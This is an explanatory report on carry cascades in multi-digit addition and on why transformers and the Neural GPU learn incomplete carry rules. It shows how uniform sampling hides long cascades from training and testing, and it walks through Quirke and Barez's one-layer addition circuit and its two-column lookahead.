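# Rare carry cascades and incomplete addition algorithms in transformers

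## How carries travel through a sum, and how a transformer adds

In column addition, a carry is the 1 that moves to the next column when a column's digits total 10 or more. The sum 54321 + 12345 = 66666 has no carries, so each answer digit is just the sum of the two digits in its column. In 77778 + 22222 = 100000, the units column produces a carry that travels through the other four columns, turns each of them into a 0, and becomes the leading 1. Some transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, answer almost every randomly drawn sum correctly but still fail on sums like the second one. These failures raise the questions of how a network can add this well with an incomplete rule for carrying, and how anyone could tell from its test score that the rule is incomplete.

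Addition is a good task for testing an account of how a network works, because anyone can compute the right answer and say in advance which sums are hard. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) chose it for that reason in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*. They could focus their tests on long runs of carries, where a wrong account is most likely to fail.

### Three types of column

The column sum is the sum of the two digits in one place, not counting any carry from the column to its right. It ranges from 0 to 18. The incoming carry is never more than 1, since the largest possible total is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. A column therefore produces a carry only if its column sum is 10 or more, or if its column sum is 9 and it receives a carry.

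A generating column sums to 10 or more and always sends a carry up. A blocking column sums to 8 or less and never sends one. A passing column sums to exactly 9 and sends a carry up only if it receives one. Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, call these three types generate, kill and propagate. Quirke and colleagues label the 9 case "uncertain" because the column's own digits do not determine whether it sends a carry.

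The type decides only what goes up. Whatever its type, a column that receives a carry writes a digit one higher than it otherwise would, with 9 rolling over to 0. The sum 555 + 448 = 1003 shows a carry starting and passing:

| Column | Digits | Column sum | Type | Carry in | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 5, 8 | 13 | generating | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Tens | 5, 4 | 9 | passing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
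| Hundreds | 5, 4 | 9 | passing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Thousands | none | – | – | 1 | 1 | – |

A carry cascade is a carry that starts in a generating column and travels through one or more passing columns directly above it. Its length is the number of passing columns it travels through, so this cascade has length 2 and the one in 77778 + 22222 has length 4. The length excludes the column where the carry starts and the place where it ends, so 16 + 27 = 43 has a carry but no cascade.

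Here the cascade ended because there were no more columns. More often, another column stops it. In 2555 + 1448 = 4003, the thousands column sums to 3, so the arriving carry raises it to 4 and no carry goes further. A generating column also ends a cascade, because it produces a carry whether or not one arrives. In 7555 + 6448 = 14003, the thousands column sums to 13, so the arriving carry changes the digit from 3 to 4 but has no effect further up.

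A run of passing columns matters even when no carry enters it. In 555 + 444 = 999, all three columns are passing columns, and there is no carry for them to pass. Increasing the last digit of 444 by one gives 555 + 445 = 1000, which changes every digit of the answer. Kim and No count any unbroken run of passing columns as a chain, whether or not a carry passes through it, because the digit to the left of the run depends on the columns to its right in either case.

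### What goes on inside the network

A transformer processes text as a sequence of units called tokens. In the small addition models, each digit is a separate token, so "555+448=" is eight tokens. The network uses these to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The most probable one becomes the first digit of the answer, and the network runs again with that digit added to the end of the text. Writing 1003 takes four runs, and the model cannot change a digit it has already written.

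A transformer keeps a list of numbers at each token's position and updates these lists through a fixed sequence of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head assigns weights to the current position and the earlier ones, then mixes their contents into the current position according to those weights. Quirke and Barez (2023) point out in *Understanding Addition In Transformers* that only heads can move information between positions. The MLP is a small network that works on each position separately and combines the information heads bring there. To add 5 and 8 in a column, the network needs a head to bring the two digits together before an MLP can compute the answer digit, 3.

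Carries need a second round of the same work, because information about one column has to reach the position that writes another column's digit. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) studied two-layer models that process all positions at once and found that the first layer mostly adds the digits in each place. In the second layer, the attention heads determine which places need a carried 1, and the final MLP adds it. Kruthoff found the same arrangement in small models that write one token at a time.

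Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its loss, which is higher when the model assigns less probability to the right answer. For one digit, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The addition studies by Quirke and his co-authors average this loss over all answer digits. Exact-match accuracy is the share of questions on which every digit of the answer is right, so an answer with five correct digits out of six scores the same as one with none.

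Neither number shows how the model arrives at its digits. To find out, researchers look for the circuit, the set of components that together carry out a computation, and test their guesses by intervening on the network while it runs. One method is ablation, which disables a component and records what the model then gets wrong. If disabling a head spoils the sums with carries and leaves the others intact, the head probably helps with carrying. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways to disable a component: replace its output with zero, with its average, or with a value from some other input. The choice matters because a circuit may pass the test under one replacement and fail it under another. A component can also look useless under ablation only because another one does the same job.

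Activation patching, as defined in *MURANO* (2026), a paper on software for such experiments, means taking an internal value from a run on one input, inserting it at the same place during a run on another input, and measuring how the output changes. Suppose a model writes four-digit answers to 555 + 444 and 555 + 445, namely 0999 and 1000, and an experimenter copies the output of one head from the second run into the first. If the leading digit changes from 0 to 1, that head's output contained information about the carry. A careful experimenter also copies the same head's output between 555 + 445 and 555 + 446. Both sums have the carry, so the leading digit should stay at 1. If it changes, the patch is doing something less specific than passing on a carry.

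### Writing the answer from the top

People write numbers from the highest digit down, and a model trained on ordinary text has to do the same. This order, called forward output, is the reverse of the direction in which carries travel. It causes no problem in 54321 + 12345, because every column is a blocking column and the model can rule out a carry into any column by checking the next one down. In 555 + 448 = 1003, the leading 1 depends on a carry that starts in the units column, so the model has to work out the whole cascade before it writes any digits.

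*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) states as a lemma that any procedure that outputs the highest digit first needs access to all digits of both numbers from the start. In 555 + 444 = 0999, for example, raising any one of the six digits by one turns its column into a generating column, with only passing columns above it. The leading digit then changes from 0 to 1 (565 + 444 = 1009, 655 + 444 = 1099), so a correct procedure has to read all six digits before it outputs the first digit of the sum.

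A model's lookahead depth is the number of lower columns it uses to decide whether a digit receives a carry. The leading digit of 555 + 448 requires a depth of 3, because the hundreds and tens columns each sum to 9 and the carry therefore depends on the units column. A cascade of length k requires a depth of k + 1 at the digit where it ends. A model with a smaller depth can be wrong only when every column within its reach sums to 9, which is rare in random sums. The one-layer model that Quirke and Barez trained has this weakness.

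The order of the input adds to the difficulty. The model reads "555+448=" from left to right, so the hundreds column is complete once the first 4 arrives, but the units column is complete only once the 8 does. The first answer digit depends on whether the units column produces a carry, and only one token, the equals sign, comes between the 8 and that digit.

Once that first digit is in place, the rest of the cascade is easier to compute. A leading 1 in 1003 means that the hundreds column sent up a carry. Because the hundreds column is a passing column, it must also have received a carry, so its digit must be 0. The same reasoning applies to the tens. In forward output, most of the difficulty of a long cascade is therefore in computing the digit at its upper end.

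### Writing the answer from the units

Reversed output avoids the problem by writing the units digit first, so that 555 + 448 gives 3001. Lee and colleagues state in their second lemma that, in this order, each new digit requires only the two operand digits in its column and the carry from the column below. This is the method taught in school, but a person using it writes down the carry or remembers it. The model's output contains only answer digits, so the model has to get the carry another way.

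It turns out that the digits already written contain it. Let a and b be the two operand digits of a column and c its answer digit. Ordinary column addition guarantees that

a + b + carry in = c + 10 × carry out,

and so

a + b − c = 10 × carry out − carry in.

Both carries are 0 or 1, so the right side has four possible values. The difference a + b − c is 0 if no carry came in or went out, −1 if one came in but none went out, 10 if one went out but none came in, and 9 if one came in and one went out. In *Position Coupling*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) use the fact that a column sends a carry to the next column exactly when this difference is 9 or 10.

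In generating and blocking columns, the operand digits alone determine the outgoing carry. In a passing column, where a + b is 9, the answer digit is also needed. It is 0 if a carry came in, and therefore also went out, and 9 if none did. In the example that Cho and colleagues give, 53 + 49 = 102, the digits 5 and 4 in the tens column look as if they produce no carry, but the 0 beneath them shows that they do.

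With this rule, the model adds 555 + 448 in small steps. The units give 13, so it writes 3. For the tens, 5 + 8 − 3 = 10 indicates a carry from the units, so the sum is 5 + 4 + 1 = 10 and the model writes 0. For the hundreds, 5 + 4 − 0 = 9 indicates a carry from the tens, and the digit is again 0. The same check on the hundreds gives the final 1. Each step needs at most five digits, two from the new column and three from the column just finished, whether the cascade has length 2 or 200, because the last digit written already reflects the earlier carries.

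The drawback of this economy is that one wrong digit can make every digit above it wrong. If the model writes 9 instead of 0 in the tens column, the next step recovers no carry and writes 9 in the hundreds column as well. The last step then writes 0, so the result is 0993 instead of 1003.

Cho and colleagues proved that a transformer with one layer and two attention heads can carry out this procedure. Their design gives digits of the same place the same position number so that the heads can find them. One head gathers the two operand digits of the next column. The other sums the three digits of the column just written, giving a + b + c, where a and b are the operand digits and c is the result digit. The MLP subtracts c twice to get a + b − c, determines the carry from this value, and produces the next digit. The maximum length of the numbers this design can add grows exponentially with the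 size of the vector it keeps at each position. In practice, models trained on sums of up to 30 digits kept more than 95% exact-match accuracy on sums of up to 200 digits.

A short rule can produce the sum in reversed order, and early experiments suggested that models learn it easily. Lee and colleagues trained a model of about 10.6 million parameters (adjustable weights) on three-digit addition. The model learned to add perfectly from about 2,500 examples with reversed output, while its accuracy with forward output levelled off slightly above 85%, even with 10,000 examples.

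Later results make the advantage of reversed output look less general. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained a model of the same size to add four numbers of up to three digits each, and it learned faster with forward output. Even with reversed output, the model mastered the highest digit first and the lowest last, the opposite of the order in which carries travel. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Under random sampling, the leading digit of an operand is statistically related to the leading digit of the answer, but lower digits show no such relation until the model has partly learned the carries. When they replaced the thousands digit of every training answer with a random one, the model failed to learn the lower digits, even though it wrote those first and the correct rule for them doesn't involve the thousands digit. Reversed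 output therefore makes a simple and complete carry rule available to the model, but the statistics of the training examples may lead it to learn addition differently.

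## How random sampling hides long cascades

The simplest way to produce addition questions is uniform sampling, which draws every digit of both numbers independently, with 0 to 9 equally likely. This gives a model plenty of practice at carrying, but long cascades are so rare that a training set of ordinary size may contain none, and a random test set will probably contain none either. Because the digits are independent, one can calculate how rare they are.

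### Counting cascades

Of the 100 equally likely pairs of digits in a column, 45 sum to 10 or more, 10 sum to exactly 9 (0 + 9, 1 + 8, ..., 9 + 0), and 45 sum to 8 or less. A column is therefore generating with probability 0.45, passing with probability 0.10 and blocking with probability 0.45. *On the Number of Iterations Required by von Neumann Addition* (Grübel and Reimers, 2001) gives the generating probability for any base b as (b − 1)/(2b), which is 0.45 in decimal and 0.25 in binary.

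With these probabilities, carries are common. The tens column receives one 45% of the time, the hundreds column 49.5% of the time, and the columns above that almost exactly half the time. A random ten-digit sum has about 4.9 carries on average.

Several carries in a row are common too, and they need not be difficult. Zhao and colleagues built a "hard carry" test in which every column must send up the largest possible carry. Their example for two numbers, 999 + 999 = 1998, has three carries but no passing column. Each column generates its own carry, so a model can get every digit right by checking only one column below it. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks*, found that selecting sums for cascade length produced harder questions, while selecting them for their number of consecutive carries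 did not.

A cascade of length at least k needs a generating column with k passing columns directly above it. For any given starting column, the probability of this is 0.45 × 10^(−k). The starting column must also have k columns above it, which leaves n − k possible starting columns in an n-digit sum. The expected number of such cascades in one sum is therefore

(n − k) × 0.45 × 10^(−k).

For ten-digit numbers and k = 3, this is 7 × 0.45 × 0.001 = 0.00315, or about 32 cascades in 10,000 questions. The other lengths follow in the same way:

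| Cascade length | Expected number in 10,000 ten-digit questions | Expected number in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 4,050 | 405,000 |
| 2 or more | 360 | 36,000 |
| 3 or more | 32 | 3,150 |
| 4 or more | 2.7 | 270 |
| 5 or more | 0.2 | 22 |
| 6 or more | 0.02 | 1.8 |
| 7 or more | 0.001 | 0.14 |
| 8 or more | 0.0001 | 0.009 |
| 9 | under 0.00001 | 0.00045 |

Each extra passing column makes a cascade slightly more than ten times rarer. A test of 10,000 random questions has about an 80% chance of containing no cascade of length 5 or more. To get one cascade of length 9, such as 5555555555 + 4444444445 = 10000000000, a tester would need about 2.2 billion random questions on average. There are 45 billion ten-digit sums with a cascade of this length, because the units column can be any of 45 pairs and each of the other nine columns can be any of ten. They are rare because there are 10^20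 ten-digit sums in total.

Published counts agree with the formula. Sabbaghi and colleagues include the generating column in a cascade's length, so their lengths are one higher than those used here. Converted to the lengths used here, their results show that 99.8% of random 50-digit sums had no cascade longer than 3. The formula gives the expected number of longer cascades per sum as 46 × 0.45 × 10^(−4), or about 0.2%. For five-digit sums, they report that length 3 occurs about 8.3 times in 10,000, and the formula gives 8.6.

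Quirke and colleagues report that the "deepest-cascade class" makes up about 3 in 10,000 ten-digit questions. That matches the table's row for length 4 or more, and one of their examples, 55555 + 44446 = 100001, has a cascade of length 4. A cascade through all nine available columns is about 600,000 times rarer. Their training runs process between 1 and 4 million examples. If uniform sampling supplied all of them, a run of 4 million ten-digit questions would contain roughly 1,080 cascades of length 4 or more and about seven of length 6 or more. About one such run in 550 would contain a cascade of length 9.

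### What a short lookahead costs

Suppose a model with forward output has a lookahead depth of d and writes a digit without a carry whenever all d columns it checks sum to 9. At depth 2, this model gets 555 + 448 wrong because it writes the leading digit as 0 instead of 1.

This rule fails when a carry travels through at least d passing columns, and only then. The share of wrong answers is therefore close to the expected number of cascades of length d or more:

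error rate ≈ (n − d) × 0.45 × 10^(−d).

For ten-digit numbers, the error rate is about 3.6% at depth 2, 0.3% at depth 3 and 0.03% at depth 4. So a model that uses columns at most three places to the right still has an exact-match accuracy of 99.7%, although the leading digit of a ten-digit sum can depend on all ten columns. Researchers can also invert the formula to estimate a model's depth from its measured error rate.

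The formula is an approximation because it gives the expected number of cascades per question, while exact-match accuracy is measured over whole questions, and one question can contain two cascades. The difference matters at depth 1, where the expected number is 0.405 per question but only 35% of questions contain a cascade. At depth 2, the expected number is 0.0360 and 3.57% of questions contain a cascade. At greater depths the difference is negligible.

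A model could instead write the digit with a carry whenever all the columns it checks are passing columns. It would fail when no carry enters the run, either because the column below the run is a blocking column or because the run starts at the units. Blocking columns are as common as generating ones, so the first case contributes the same error as before. The second case adds 10^(−d), which brings the total for depth 2 to about 4.6%. Leaving out the carry is therefore slightly more accurate under uniform sampling, because nothing carries into the units column.

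Sabbaghi and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on sums of up to five digits and tested them on longer ones. Accuracy fell sharply as the cascades became longer. But they point out that these failures had no tangible effect on average performance, because they drew their main test questions uniformly at random, and such questions seldom contain a long cascade.

### Why longer sums help so little

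Longer numbers make a shallow model's errors easier to detect because they have more places where a cascade can start. With a limit at depth 3, the error rate is 0.3% for ten digits, 0.8% for 20 and about 4.3% for 100. Longer numbers help much less when the limit is deeper. The number of starting places grows roughly in proportion to the number of digits, but each additional passing column makes a cascade ten times less likely. The longest cascade in a typical sum therefore grows only logarithmically, by about one column when the numbers become ten times longer.

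Computer designers worked this out in the 1940s, because the time a machine needed for an addition depended on how far the carries travelled. The classic source is a 1946 report by Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann, *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument*. According to *Addition in log2 n + O(1) Steps on Average*, by Beigel, Gasarch and colleagues, the report showed that the longest carry sequence in a sum of two random n-digit binary numbers has an average length of at most log2 n. Schay later put the average at about log2 n − 0.65. *Fast Carry Logic for Digital Computers*, written by Gilchrist, Pomerene and Wong (1955) at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, gave an average of only five stages for 40-digit binary additions, where log2 40 is 5.3. It proposed a circuit that signals when the carries have finished, so that the machine need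 not always allow time for the worst case.

Knuth later derived a formula for any base, which Grübel and Reimers restate. It gives the average number of rounds in a procedure that adds all columns at once, then adds all the resulting carries at once, and repeats this until no carries remain. Since the number of rounds is the length of the longest cascade plus 2, the formula implies that the longest cascade for n-digit decimal numbers averages about log10 n − 0.6, apart from a small periodic term. That is 1.4 passing columns for 100-digit numbers, 2.4 for 1,000 digits and 5.4 for a million. Two random numbers would need about 1.5 billion digits each for their sum to have an even chance of containing a cascade of length 9.

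Beigel and colleagues give a short proof of the logarithmic limit, which also shows why a long cascade is a sign that the two numbers are related. Their proof is for binary numbers, but the idea also applies to decimal. In a run of passing columns, each digit of one number is 9 minus the digit above it in the other. Someone who has the first number can therefore reconstruct that stretch of the second from the run's position and length. Stating a position among n digits takes about log10 n digits. If the run is much longer than that, the description is shorter than the stretch it replaces, and random digits can rarely be shortened this way.

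The numbers people add in ordinary use are often related. Two four-digit numbers that total 10,000, such as 3742 + 6258, produce a carry at every position from the lowest nonzero digit to the top, so the cascade covers all four digits unless the numbers end in zero. Such sums come up when someone checks change against a banknote or confirms that two shares add up to 100.00%. Yuen (1974), in *Comment on "Some New Results on Average Worst Case Carry"*, made a similar objection to early work on adders, which claimed that most carries are short. That claim assumes evenly distributed numbers, but most integers in real computations are small. The usual binary code for a small negative integer begins with a long string of ones, so adding it to another number can cause a long cascade. Yuen warned that an engineer who relied on the theoretical average would probably find the adder slower than expected.

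Programmers face the same problem when they test ordinary software. *Leveraging SIMD for Accelerating Large-number Arithmetic* (Das, Bichhawat and Patel, 2026) presents a fast addition routine that treats each block of 64 binary digits as one column. A separate branch of the code handles cascades and runs only when one carry causes another. A random column has a 1 in 2^64 chance of passing a carry on. Das and colleagues used 100,000 random test cases for operand sizes from 512 to 32,768 binary digits, and the branch never ran, so these cases could not have exposed a bug in it. The branch ran only on "pathological" cases that they constructed to trigger it.

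### The Neural GPU

*Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) reported this kind of failure the year before the transformer appeared. The Neural GPU, which Kaiser and Sutskever had introduced a year earlier, is a convolutional network, in which each position updates its contents from those of its neighbours using weights shared by all positions. Unlike a transformer, which usually has a fixed number of layers, the Neural GPU repeats its updates as many times as the input is long. This gives a carry enough steps to move across the whole sum one column at a time, so a lack of steps cannot explain a failure on long carries.

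Price and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right, and the trained models still answered more than 99% of random 100-digit sums correctly. But the models failed when the researchers constructed sums in which a carry had to travel a long way. In binary, the typical model failed beyond about 20 carry steps, and in decimal, most models became unreliable after about six.

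Price and colleagues count carries, while this report counts passing columns. They note that a 20-digit sum can carry for at most 20 digits. The first carry comes from the generating column and the other 19 from passing columns, so a run of k carries is a cascade of length k − 1. In binary, half of all columns are passing columns and a quarter are generating columns. By the formula, only about one in 50,000 random 100-digit binary sums contains a cascade of length 20 or more, which is why the random test did not reveal the problem.

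Price and colleagues trained the same decimal model 1,121 times with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the training data. For each model, they recorded the number of carries at which the error rate passed 50%. This number was between 7 and 9 for 94% of the models and at least 33 for another 5.5%, with hardly any in between. About 1% reached 52 or more, and the best model reached 112. Extrapolating from these results, Price and colleagues estimated that finding a model able to carry across 1,000 digits would take 200 million seeds.

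Some models were also trained on extra sums with long carries. The training numbers had 20 digits, so no carry could travel further. These models usually answered correctly when a carry ran for 20 digits, but not when it ran for 30. The extra sums taught them to handle the carry lengths in the data, but not a rule that works for any length.

One model that multiplied random 100-digit numbers with less than 1% error failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single-digit numbers when the experimenters padded each number with a long string of leading zeros. Models with different seeds failed on different pairs, so Price and colleagues concluded that averaging several models would remove these errors. Averaging would not help with long carries, because the models consistently failed on those. Agreement among separately trained models is therefore weak evidence that their answer is right, at least when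 they all lacked the same training examples.

### Why the breakdown follows the frequency

Price and colleagues linked the breakdown points to how often long carries occur in random data. They put the chance of carrying for k digits at roughly 2^(−k) in binary and 10^(−k) in decimal, so a run of twenty carries in binary and a run of six in decimal each have a chance of about one in a million. The network failed at a similar level of rarity in both bases. If it simply had trouble moving information over long distances, it should have failed after a similar number of columns in both.

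The binary result is weaker evidence than it looks because, if the binary training numbers also had 20 digits, their length alone could explain a breakdown at 20 carries. Length cannot explain the decimal result, since most of those models failed long before 20 carries. By the formula, cascades of length 6 or more occur in about one in 160,000 random 20-digit decimal sums, and cascades of length 8 or more in about one in 19 million. The decimal models usually broke down at 7 to 9 carries, and even a large training set contains few or no cascades that long.

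Training reduces the average loss, so the benefit of a better carry rule depends on how many training questions it affects. For ten-digit sums in forward output, increasing the lookahead depth from 2 to 3 corrects about 3.3% of answers. Going from 3 to 4 corrects 0.3%, and going from 6 to 7 corrects about one answer in 600,000. Even if the model gives the right digit a probability of only 0.01 on those rarest sums, for a loss of 4.6, the average loss rises by less than 0.00001. Training therefore puts strong pressure on a model to learn the first few steps of lookahead and almost none to learn the later ones.

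The statistical effect of a carry fades with distance at the same rate. Moj (2026), in *Biorthogonal eigenvectors of the Holte carry matrix and cascade-free enumeration*, treats carries as a Markov chain, in which the probabilities at each step depend only on the result of the previous one. A decimal column produces a carry with probability 0.55 if it receives one and 0.45 if it does not, a difference of 0.1. Two columns up, the difference is 0.01, and each further column divides it by ten. In Moj's analysis, this factor of 1/10 is the chain's second eigenvalue, which equals 1/N in base N. A model that relies on correlations between the lower columns and a high answer digit will therefore get a clear signal from the nearest column and almost none from one seven places down.

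Cascades beyond a certain length are so rare in random data that the data contain practically no evidence about how to handle them. A complete rule and an incomplete one fit random training and test examples equally well. But a model won't necessarily learn the incomplete one. 5.5% of Neural GPU models lasted beyond 33 carries, while 94% failed by 9, even though both groups had the same kind of training data. What a model does with longer cascades depends on its architecture, its output order and its random seed.

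Some transformers perform well past that point. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) first trained models on sums of up to ten digits. Over ten more rounds, they had each model answer slightly longer sums, up to 19 digits, and trained it on its own answers. They then tested the models on sums with long cascades, including some in which the carry crossed all 20 columns. Uniform sampling produces such a 20-digit sum about once in 2 × 10^19 questions, and the training data contained none.

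With reversed output, accuracy stayed nearly perfect at every cascade length, as one would expect if the model had learned to recover each carry from the column it had just written. A cascade of length 2 already uses every step of that rule, and longer cascades only repeat those steps, so the rarity of long cascades does not hurt accuracy. With forward output, accuracy fell to 80% on the longest cascades, still far better than a fixed lookahead of a few columns could achieve.

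## The truncated carry rule in a one-layer transformer

Quirke and Barez found a fixed lookahead of this kind in a small transformer that adds five-digit numbers. Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum had noticed in 2022 that such a model learns each answer digit along its own training curve, but they did not identify the circuits responsible. Quirke and Barez described a circuit for most of the digits, and their description predicts which sums the model gets wrong.

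The model has a single layer, with three attention heads and an MLP. Given a question such as 54321+77779=, it outputs a six-digit answer from left to right, here 132100. The first digit is 0 when the sum has only five digits. Quirke and Barez trained the model on about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions. Its loss was still low on new questions, so it cannot be relying on memorised answers.

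### Three columns for each digit

Take the thousands digit of 2580 + 1450 = 4030. The thousands column sums to 3, the hundreds column to 9 and the tens column to 13, so a carry starts in the tens, travels through the hundreds and raises the 3 to a 4. To write this digit, the model uses each of its three heads on a different column:

- The digit-sum head reads the thousands column and supplies the last digit of its sum, which has ten possible values.
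- The next-column head reads the hundreds column and signals whether it is generating, passing or blocking.
- The lower-column head reads the tens column and signals only whether it is generating.

The MLP then combines the three signals. There are 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, and Quirke and Barez propose that the MLP has memorised the right answer digit for each of them. The digit sum only fixes the starting value. The other two signals decide whether to add 1 to it:

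| Next column down | Column below that | Carry added |
|---|---|---|
| generating | generating | 1 |
| generating | not generating | 1 |
| passing | generating | 1 |
| passing | not generating | 0 |
| blocking | generating | 0 |
| blocking | not generating | 0 |

Five of these six rows are correct whatever the rest of the sum is. The exception is a passing column above a non-generating one. The lower column may be either blocking or passing, and if it is passing, it may send up a carry it received from further down. The lower-column head does not distinguish blocking from passing, so the model leaves out the carry in both cases.

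For the hundreds digit, each head moves one column to the right. The model therefore reads the tens column three times over the course of an answer, once with each head, and uses a different fact about it each time. On a plot of where the heads attend, this movement looks like a pair of staircases, one for each number. Models trained on 10-digit and 15-digit sums have the same three-column-wide staircases, so the lookahead does not grow with the length of the numbers.

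The lowest digits need less, because the tens digit has only one column below it and the units digit has none. How the model handles the two highest digits is less clear. It learned them faster than the middle ones and ended with a lower loss on them. Quirke and Barez assume that the model has spare capacity at that point and uses a better procedure there, but did not work out the details.

### How far the ablations support the circuit

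The best evidence is for the digit-sum head. Quirke and Barez replaced the output of one head at a time with its average and measured the loss on questions that need no carrying. Without the digit-sum head, the loss rose from 0.05 to 3.7, which is worse than the 2.3 a model would get by giving all ten digits equal probability. Disabling either of the other heads raised the loss only to 0.08. An appendix gives different figures for what appears to be the same experiment (4.7 for the digit-sum head, 0.02 and 0.06 for the others), but disabling the digit-sum head still does far more damage.

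These questions contain no carries, so they cannot show what the other two heads contribute. Quirke and Barez infer those contributions from the columns each head attends to and from a second comparison, in which the next-column head mattered more to the loss than the lower-column head. The circuit would produce that order because, under uniform sampling, the next column down generates a carry 45% of the time. The lower-column signal changes the answer only 4.5% of the time, when the next column is passing and the one below it is generating.

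A second model, trained with a different random seed and optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), provides a more specific check. It had to begin each answer with a plus sign. Quirke and Barez disabled its heads one by one. Disabling the first affected all six answer digits, disabling another affected all but the units, and disabling the third affected all but the units and tens. These are the digits that have a column at the relevant distance below them. The circuit therefore needs 6 + 5 + 4 uses of a head and six uses of the MLP, or 21 steps per answer. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024), later retitled *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, reports that its one-layer model uses exactly 21 steps.

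The role of the MLP has much less support. Quirke and Barez argue that it is large enough to store 60 answers without mixing them up, but they write of the lookup itself, "We haven't proven this experimentally." The table could also be smaller than they suggest, because the six carry combinations have only two outcomes. An MLP that first determined the carry and then added it would give the same answers with just 20 entries.

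They also disabled the model's processing at one token position at a time and found that only the six positions from the equals sign onward mattered, with each one mainly affecting a single answer digit. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a one-layer transformer has to behave this way. The heads read the other positions before the layer has processed them, so they read only the original tokens. Anything the layer computes at one position can influence only the digit written from that position, unless it changes a digit that the model later reads back. The model therefore cannot store a carry for later use and has to recompute it for every answer digit.

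### Running the rule by hand

Quirke and Barez also published the circuit as pseudocode. It goes through the columns from the highest to the lowest and keeps no information from one column to the next. For each column, it adds the two digits, then adds 1 if the next column down sums to 10 or more, or if that column sums to exactly 9 and the one below it sums to 10 or more. It then keeps the last digit of the total.

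One line of the published version contains what must be a misprint. It checks for a carry from the next column down only if that column lies above the units, which would make the program ignore every direct carry out of the units column and answer 25 + 79 with 94. The other two checks do include the units column. With the line corrected in the same way, and with a leading zero on each number to make room for the extra digit, the program gives the following results:

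| Sum | Digit | Column sum | Next column down | Column below that | Carry added | Digit written | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 + 79 | hundreds | 0 | 9 | 14 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | tens | 9 | 14 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | units | 14 | – | – | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 445 + 555 | thousands | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | hundreds | 9 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | tens | 9 | 10 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | units | 10 | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

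The first sum has a cascade of length 1, and the program gets it right. The second has a cascade of length 2, and the program outputs 0000 instead of 1000. The error is in the thousands digit, where both columns the program checks sum to 9. When the lower of these columns sums to 9, the program should also check the column below it, as it already does for the higher one. A complete rule would continue down the columns until it reached one that does not sum to 9.

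The answer 0000 is also inconsistent, since the 0 in the hundreds place implies a carry that is missing from the thousands digit. The program cannot detect this because it computes each digit separately.

Longer cascades produce more wrong digits. For 55555 + 44445 = 100000, the program writes 099000. The three lowest digits are right, but the carry is missing from the thousands upward. In a five-digit sum, every such failure makes the answer too small by exactly 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000, depending on whether the carry started in the units, tens or hundreds column. A researcher could therefore recognise a two-column rule from a list of a model's wrong answers, without looking inside the network.

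### Why the lookahead stops at two columns

Quirke and Barez assume that the model is too small and has too few steps to handle both direct carries and cascades accurately, so training favours direct carries because they are more common. A single layer makes a long lookahead difficult but not impossible. A head could attend to all the lower columns, giving each a tenth of the weight of the one above it. Its output would be proportional to the combined value of the lower digits, and the MLP would only have to check whether that value is large enough to produce a carry. This check gets harder with more columns, because the MLP has to distinguish a total of 99 from 100 with two columns, but 99,999 from 100,000 for the leading digit of a five-digit sum.

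The two-valued signal from the lower-column head also explains why the model omits the carry in ambiguous cases. Suppose the next column is passing and the lower column is not generating. In uniform data, the lower column is then blocking in 45 of 55 cases and passing in the other ten. A passing column receives a carry about half the time, so a carry arrives in only about 9% of these cases. A model with only these signals minimises its loss by giving the digit without a carry a probability of about 0.91. On an actual cascade, it therefore gives the correct digit a probability of only about 0.09, which is a loss of about 2.4 on that digit.

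Rarity in the training data cannot be the whole explanation, because Quirke and Barez had already made cascades more frequent than they would be under uniform sampling, to speed up training. Adding more cascades raises the 9% chance of a carry, but the model's answer changes only once a carry is more likely than not. That would take roughly ten times as many cascades, and the model would then make the opposite mistake on sums where no carry arrives. As long as the head merges passing and blocking columns, no mix of training questions can make the model right both with and without an incoming carry.

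The three-column pattern also appears without added cascades, so they did not cause it. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer model on digits drawn uniformly and independently. They found the same division of work between the heads, and the loss fluctuated much more on continued carries than on direct ones. They attribute the fluctuation to heads that cover only three adjacent columns, too few for a long cascade.

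Qiu and colleagues' formula for a correct answer digit has the same limit. It uses the digit's own column and the two columns below it, and they state that the transformer needs these three pairs of digits for an accurate result. The formula gives a leading digit of 0 for 445 + 555, but the correct digit is 1. A researcher who used the formula as the definition of addition would wrongly conclude that the two-column circuit is complete.

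### How the gap came to light

Quirke and Barez first worked out what any correct addition procedure has to do. Three operations act on a single column: Base Add adds its digits without regard to carries, Make Carry 1 checks whether it generates a carry, and Make Sum 9 checks whether its digits sum to 9. Two others link columns. Use Carry 1 adds a carry from the column to the right, and Use Sum 9 passes a carry through a column that sums to 9. When several columns in a row sum to 9, Use Sum 9 has to work from right to left, but the model writes its answer starting from the leftmost digit. They therefore had reason to expect a weakness before anyone had looked for one in the model.

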